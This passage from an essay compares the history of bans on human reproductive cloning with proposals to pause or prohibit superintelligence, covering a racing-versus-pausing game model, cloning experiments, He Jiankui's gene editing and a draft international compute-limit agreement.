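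In their model, two states each choose once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. Five quantities determine the rest:

- Δ is the lead that the stronger state has in capability. At zero, the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win. At C = 3, it is three times as bad as winning is good. Both states pay it, whichever one caused it.
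- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.
- s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which leaves a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this on surveys in which many AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to very bad outcomes.

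Racing makes a state faster but less safe. The speed boost is B = (1 − s)/σ. If two states are level, one that races while the other pauses wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᴮ).

Suppose that the states are level, the loser gets nothing (W = 1), uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1) and losing control is three times as bad as winning is good (C = 3). The boost is then 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins 81.8 per cent of the time. Its average payoff from a win is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, so racing is worth 0.818 × 0.40 = 0.327. If it paused as well, it would win half the time at no risk, which is worth 0.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

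| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| State races | 0.327 | −0.025 |

In what Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world, each state does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

For two states that are level, their formulas give two thresholds:

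- Pausing pays if the rival pauses when C ≥ ½ × W/(1 − s) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) − 1. In the example, this is 1.59.
- Pausing pays even if the rival races when C ≥ ½ × sW/(1 − s) × (eᴮ − 1) − 1. In the example, this is 8.86.

Below 1.59, both states race, though both may regret it. Above 8.86, both pause without needing to trust each other. Between these values, a treaty could work if each state could check that the other was keeping it.

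The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the loser keeps some of the benefits (W = 0.7), both thresholds fall, to 0.81 and 5.91. If uncertainty doubles, they fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing gives a smaller advantage. But if governments think racing carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15, the lower threshold rises to 2.93.

A large lead causes a different problem. Suppose C is still 3, but one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader would pause even if its rival raced, but the rival would race, because cutting corners is its only real chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. American politicians who want to be well ahead before agreeing to any limits may therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

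The same formula helps explain why governments could ban reproductive cloning so easily. If being first brings no advantage (W = 0), the lower threshold is −1, so pausing is the better choice even if an accident would do no harm.

The result depends on the strong assumption that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and gets the full reward. The payoff of 0.5 reflects each state's 50% chance of winning. This describes careful development better than it does the prohibitions proposed in Britain and the United States, under which nobody would win. A government that expected little from an indefinite ban would need a much higher C before it agreed. In the model, pausing also removes all risk of catastrophe, which no safety researcher could promise.

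Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, acknowledge other simplifications. Their model has only two states, treats each as one rational person, and ends the race when one wins. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Its formulas cannot determine how large C is, which is what people disagree about. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be safe can accept all the mathematics and still want to race.

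They argue governments increasingly take the danger seriously. Their evidence includes a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures; a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that November; and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. But governments created those institutes to test AI models while companies continued to build them, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. Governments may rate the risk higher than they did in 2022 and still put C well below the threshold.

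### Developers who want to slow down

Some people building AI think losing control of it would do great harm. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Both supported the Sanders and Casar bill, as did several other employees of leading AI companies.

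Their employers have not gone as far. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. None of these steps would prohibit superintelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is also spending heavily on AI, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

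A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so a chief executive can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still not go first. Established companies may also benefit from rules that newer competitors cannot afford to follow. When BIO offered to honour a moratorium on human cloning in 1997, none of its members had to give up a product or trust a competitor to do the same.

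## Whether the bans are why no cloned child is known to have been born

In November 2007, Brendan Tobin, a co-author of the United Nations University's report on cloning, warned that unless governments outlawed reproductive cloning everywhere, it was "just a matter of time until cloned individuals share the planet". Live Science reported his warning and added that most experts thought the first human clone was not far off. Governments never agreed on a binding worldwide ban, and nobody is known to have cloned a child.

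National bans may be why no cloned child is known to have been born, since dozens of countries had them. But scientists' own norms, funding rules, the difficulty of the procedure, a shortage of donated eggs and a lack of customers could each help to explain it too.

### Countries without a law

Well over half of the world's countries have no ban on reproductive cloning, and none of them has had a confirmed birth of a cloned child. Most of these countries provide only weak evidence about the effect of bans, because they have few laboratories that could clone any mammal. Better evidence comes from countries that had the skills but no ban, such as Russia between 2007 and 2010 and, above all, the United States, which has hundreds of private fertility clinics.

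The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) concluded that a voluntary moratorium on cloning was unlikely to work, and that a legal ban would probably need substantial penalties to have any effect. It compared cloning with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In the 1970s, molecular biologists agreed to put off some gene-splicing experiments until they had safety guidelines, which they worked out around a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. According to the report, this pause held partly because the scientists able to do the work strongly supported it, and partly because most American biologists depended on federal grants that they could lose. Neither was true of cloning, since fertility clinics needed no federal money and several groups had already said they would go ahead.

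Although Congress passed no ban, US clinics did not attempt reproductive cloning. This is the best evidence against the idea that criminal statutes prevented cloned births.

American doctors did face legal risks, however. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeated its claim to authority over cloning in July 2001. Some lawyers doubted the claim, but one expert told the panel that in practice an agency has the authority it asserts until someone successfully challenges it. The panel also thought that the threat of malpractice suits would strongly deter any procedure so likely to fail. In 2001, FDA inspectors visited a laboratory that the Raelian company Clonaid had set up in West Virginia, and the company agreed not to clone anyone in the United States. The law therefore changed Clonaid's plans, but it may only have moved them abroad, since the panel expected all the groups that had declared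 an interest to work in other countries, many of which had no ban.

### What became of the people who said they would do it

Four people or groups became known for promising a cloned child. None of them produced one that anybody could confirm.

- **Richard Seed**, the Chicago physicist, made his promise around the start of 1998. He is not known to have cloned so much as an embryo.
- **Severino Antinori**, the Italian fertility doctor, was reported in April 2002 as saying that a patient was eight weeks pregnant with a clone. That November he said that a birth was due in January 2003. He never presented a mother or a child.
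- **Clonaid** announced on 27 December 2002 that a cloned girl called Eve had been born the day before. Michael Guillen, a former television science journalist, arranged for independent experts to test her DNA. The company never gave them access to the family, and he withdrew, saying that the whole thing might be a hoax. Brigitte Boisselier, who ran Clonaid, blamed a Florida lawsuit that asked a court to appoint a guardian for the child. The lawyer who brought it was Bernard Siegel, who later campaigned for research cloning at the United Nations.
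- **Panos Zavos**, Antinori's former partner, said in January 2004 that he had put a cloned embryo into a woman's womb, and a few weeks later that she was not pregnant. In 2009 he claimed to have transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women, again without a lasting pregnancy. No outside scientist verified any of this.

A DNA test could have settled within days whether Clonaid had cloned a baby. A clone's nuclear DNA matches the donor's at every point a laboratory checks, while an ordinary child shares only half of her DNA with each parent. If the company had really cloned a baby, it would have had a strong reason to allow the test.

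Antinori, Zavos and Boisselier had defended their plans in August 2001 at a workshop held for the National Research Council's panel. Boisselier argued that ordinary human reproduction often fails too. The panel answered that ordinary failures mostly come so early that the woman never notices, while clones often die late in pregnancy or after birth. Antinori and Zavos blamed the failures in animal cloning on poor culture fluid, which they thought fertility clinics had improved. The panel replied that culture fluid explained only some of the defects. Boisselier also claimed that her company could test embryos for faults in how their genes were switched on and off, but she showed no data.

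### How hard cloning a person would be

Zavos's failures, if he told the truth, are about what the animal results would predict. In most cloned mammals, 1 to 3 per cent of transferred embryos lead to a live birth. At that rate, 11 embryos would produce 0.1 to 0.3 live births on average.

In 2001, nobody could reliably grow a cloned human embryo to the stage at which it might implant. Scientific American described embryos that stopped growing as solid balls of cells, a few days after the nucleus was transferred. That changed in 2013, when the Oregon team derived stem cells from cloned human embryos that had grown for about a week. *Human embryonic stem cells derived by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2013) reports in its abstract that as few as two eggs of the best quality were enough to produce a line of stem cells. The team put no embryos into a womb, so nobody knows how many would have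 survived.

Monkeys give the closest indication of how cloning might go in humans. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reports that the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai was the first to clone monkeys with Dolly's method. The team put 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogates. Six became pregnant, and two gave birth to healthy crab-eating macaques, Zhongzhong and Huahua. The team also tried cells from adult monkeys, but the two clones born that way lived no more than a few hours, according to GeekWire. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same institute produced five clones of a young monkey whose genes its scientists had edited.

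Rhesus monkeys proved harder. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, used the 2018 method on them and obtained one live birth from 484 embryos. That clone died within 23 hours. The researchers then compared cloned embryos with embryos made by injecting a sperm into an egg, to find out what was going wrong:

1. The cloned embryos had fewer of the chemical tags on DNA that help to control which genes are active, 30.0 per cent against 39.6. They had also inherited some of the body cell's pattern of tags.
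2. Some genes that should work only from the mother's copy or only from the father's had lost this restriction.
3. Most cloned fetuses died around day 40 of pregnancy. Losses among the others peaked around day 140.
4. The placentas of the clones were overgrown and had calcium deposits.

The placenta seemed to be a large part of the problem, so the researchers gave the clone a different one. They took an embryo made by fertilization, kept its outer shell, which forms the placenta, and replaced its inner cells, which form the body, with those of a cloned embryo. They transferred 11 such embryos to seven surrogates, and one surrogate gave birth to a male that was still healthy more than two years later.

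| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Human embryos, 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crab-eating macaques, fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Crab-eating macaques, adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 42 | 2, both dead within hours |
| Gene-edited macaques, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, 2018 method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 1, dead within a day |
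| Rhesus monkeys, replaced placenta, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 1 |

Without placenta replacement, the monkey cloning experiments used 1,069 embryos and 224 surrogates to get ten live births, and three of the newborns died within a day. A clinic with the same results in women would need more than thirty surrogates for each child that lived, and most of the pregnancies would end in miscarriage. Placenta replacement looks much better, with one birth from seven surrogates, but a single success could be luck. The method also needs an ordinary embryo for every cloned one.

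Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute in London called the 2018 work "so inefficient, so hazardous and unsafe" that he doubted it was justified even in monkeys. Mu-ming Poo, who directed the Shanghai institute, told The Guardian that there was "now no barrier for cloning primate species", as BioEdge reports. Lovell-Badge was addressing safety, and Poo feasibility. A scientist who cared about the women and children would not have tried to clone a person in 2018, but one who cared only about being first might have succeeded with enough surrogates.

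Lawful research made cloning a person more feasible. A South Korean group improved the growth of cloned human embryos by adding an enzyme that removes a chemical obstacle to resetting the donor cell's genes. The Shanghai team later used the same approach to produce its cloned macaques. Neither group was trying to clone a person, but both papers are available to anyone who wants to.

### Eggs and customers

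Learning to clone a new species takes many eggs. Robert Lanza, of the biotechnology company Advanced Cell Technology, told Scientific American that with humans it was "a serious challenge getting enough good-quality egg cells to learn with". Hwang Woo-suk, the South Korean scientist whose results proved fraudulent, used more than 2,000 human eggs without obtaining a single line of cloned stem cells. The Shanghai team used more than 400 monkey eggs to produce two surviving macaques.

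The egg shortage has become less of an obstacle since then. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells*, started with 35 frozen donated eggs and got three embryos and three lines of stem cells, one of which had an extra chromosome. They still name access to eggs as one of the two main obstacles to medical use. At their rate of about 12 eggs per embryo, a clinic that wanted to transfer 79 embryos would need more than 900 eggs. If a donor gives 10 to 15 eggs at a time, that means 60 to 90 donors. The shortage therefore makes cloning expensive and hard to hide, but a wealthy clinic might still find enough donors.

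In a news item republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the law professor George Annas gives a simpler explanation, that nobody has cloned a human because there is no point. "Nobody's got a perfect genome," he says, so a copy would repeat all of someone's defects. A grieving parent would not find this convincing, and the few customers who came forward around 2001 were not looking for perfect genes. Still, weak demand may best explain something that puzzles the Stanford lawyer Henry Greely. His *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) points out that scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years, yet nobody had even announced an intention to clone a baby.

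Promises to clone a person came when it was close to impossible and stopped when it became feasible, though the laws had hardly changed over those years. If criminal penalties had been holding back many people who wanted to clone, one would expect the opposite. The early promises may have depended on publicity, which was easy to get in 2001 and much harder by 2013.

### What Karpf's argument explains

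Dave Karpf attributes the early cloners' failure to a lack of institutions and money. He thinks *Wired* believed in a heroic scientist who breaks the rules and drags society along. His example is a short story the magazine published as if it were fact in 1998, about a team at the University of Pennsylvania that secretly clones a girl named Katy. Karpf finds the plot "wildly unrealistic" because the whole team would be risking dismissal.

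Karpf's argument about money depends on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Venture capitalists accept risk, and will back a hundred companies expecting three to succeed, but they do not invest when nobody can estimate the odds. He repeats a story about Paul Berg, a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist, who met the investors behind the biotechnology company Genentech in 1984 and asked them where they had been in the 1950s and 60s, when the basic science needed funding.

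This explains the failures of Seed, Zavos and Clonaid well. None of them had a research group that could find out why clones died, while the teams that made progress all worked at established universities or institutes. It explains recent years less well. By 2018, the Oregon and Shanghai scientists had removed much of the uncertainty in the course of their own research, so investors could have roughly estimated the odds, but none is known to have come forward. The institutions with the skills did not want to clone people, and those without them no longer thought the skills were worth paying for.

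Karpf is also a little unfair to the optimists. He claims that they called cloning inevitable to avoid defending it on its merits, but two of his own examples did so, though with poor arguments. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued in *Wired* in 1997 that fear of clones was a form of racism, and Seed wrote that cloning would bring people closer to God.

The same explanation predicts the opposite for AI. Karpf compares technology to foliage, which grows towards whatever feeds it. The companies that want to build superintelligence already have large research groups and plenty of money. An employee who helps to train a more capable model is doing their job, and does not have to deceive an ethics board or risk being fired. Karpf may still be right that governments can influence which technologies get built, but for AI they would need means other than research grants.

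### Scientists' own restraint

The people best able to clone a child were researchers who had cloned animals, and most of them, having seen the results, were firmly against it. Science News' *Dolly Was Lucky* describes a ewe, cloned by the Roslin group after Dolly, that panted constantly. The team put it down within weeks, and an autopsy showed that its lungs had not developed properly. Ian Wilmut, who had led the work on Dolly, asked, "Who would be responsible for a child born with an abnormality like that?"

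Poo gave another reason in 2018, according to Axios. He said his institute had no intention of extending the work to humans and that "society will not permit" it. At the time, China prohibited reproductive cloning only through health ministry regulations, and the criminal penalty came three years later, so he seems to have been thinking of more than the law. But laws and norms are hard to separate in a case like this. Hospital lawyers, funding agencies and young researchers take a statute to mean that the question is closed, even if no prosecutor ever uses it.

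### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Norms and regulations did not stop He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese regulations already forbade starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, and scientists around the world had said it was far too early to try.

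He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and offered them fertility treatment that they would have struggled to get in China. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in place of his volunteers. His team took the kind of career risk that Karpf thinks no research group would accept. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work within days. A third child had been born by December 2019, when a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

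So a scientist at a respectable university did something that his profession condemned and his country's rules prohibited. This was easier than cloning mostly for technical reasons. Gene editing was cheap by 2018, and he could add it to IVF, which already worked. The women had ordinary pregnancies, and he did not need dozens of surrogates. He also had couples who wanted what he offered, and he apparently expected fame. If cloning had been as easy, somebody like him might well have tried it despite the regulations.

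He Jiankui's punishment may have deterred others. In 2019, Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos and start a pregnancy, though he promised to ask for permission. The Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. No case in the history of cloning comes as close to someone with the means and the will giving up because the authorities refused.

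Technical difficulty is enough to explain why there were no cloned children before 2013, because nobody could make a cloned human embryo with much chance of implanting. Since about 2018, cloning a person has been dangerous and expensive more than impossible, and the restraint of capable scientists and the lack of customers have probably mattered most. The bans gave that restraint legal backing and kept respectable clinics from reconsidering. If every cloning statute had disappeared in 2005, there would probably still be no confirmed clone today, though this is a guess.

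### Enforcing the two kinds of ban

A cloning clinic would be hard to hide for long, because it needs egg donors, surrogates, embryologists and doctors, any of whom might talk. A DNA test could also prove the offence at any time in a cloned child's life. But inspectors could easily miss the early stages, since the equipment is the same as in any IVF clinic. In the case of He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, the authorities learned of the twins only after the twins were born.

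For cloning and gene editing, finding out late about a violation is tolerable. The three gene-edited children He Jiankui created may suffer for what he did, but the state could still punish him and warn others. Punishment cannot work in the same way if somebody builds a superintelligence that escapes control, because the courts might no longer function.

A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to be far more reliable than a ban on cloning. Suppose twenty groups want to break each ban, and each ban stops any one group 95 per cent of the time. On average, one group instead of twenty would produce a cloned child, and most people would call the cloning ban a success. But the chance that at least one group would build a superintelligence is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the ban would have to stop each group about 99.7 per cent of the time. The figures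 are invented, and real groups would not succeed or fail independently, but any similar calculation leads to the same conclusion.

A ban on superintelligence would be easier to inspect than a ban on cloning in one respect. With present methods, developers need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and enough electricity to attract attention. Cloning has no comparable requirement, and its scarcest ingredient is a human egg.

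### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed plan for using that advantage comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published that November, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Since neither would trust the other, each would also be able to check compliance for itself. The main provisions are:

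- **Training limits.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- **Finding chips.** Intelligence agencies and police locate existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory.
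- **Concentrating chips.** Nobody may keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Watching how people use them.** Inspectors check whether chips are running existing models, which stays legal, or training new ones. At first they need physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of the work.
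- **Research limits.** The coalition bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It checks compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means.
- **Enforcement.** Members use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt forbidden projects if they have to.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, and lower than the computation used to train some models already in use. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for one that OpenAI released openly. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another with that much computation. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, they admit, no one knows how much computation produces a dangerous model.

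The chip limit and the training limit fit together reasonably well. An H100 performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody who hid ten such clusters and got them to work together efficiently could reach 10²⁴ in about ten weeks. That would be difficult, but inspectors would have to look for this sort of cheating, and the chips would cost about $5 million, which is not much for a government or a rich company.

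Scher and colleagues believe that the plan would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it at the time. They name several things that could defeat it:

- Governments do not have the political will to adopt it.
- Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computation. A limit that is safe when the agreement begins may not stay safe.
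- The longer governments wait, the more chips there will be in the world, and the more companies may learn to make them. AI systems may also start to speed up AI research, leaving less time to react.
- Countries may stay out. The researchers estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, somebody else would catch up within perhaps a couple of years.

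They also accept that the agreement would have drawbacks even if it worked. People would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. A government would accept these drawbacks only if it believed the danger was large, and people disagree about that.

The research limits are probably the weakest part. Inspectors can count chips, but a better training method is an idea, and a few people can work on it without a large cluster. Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers here, which is reasonable because AI research involves many people and some of them already worry about it. But He Jiankui told several American scientists about his plans or his results before the announcement. Some urged him to stop, and none alerted the public in time.
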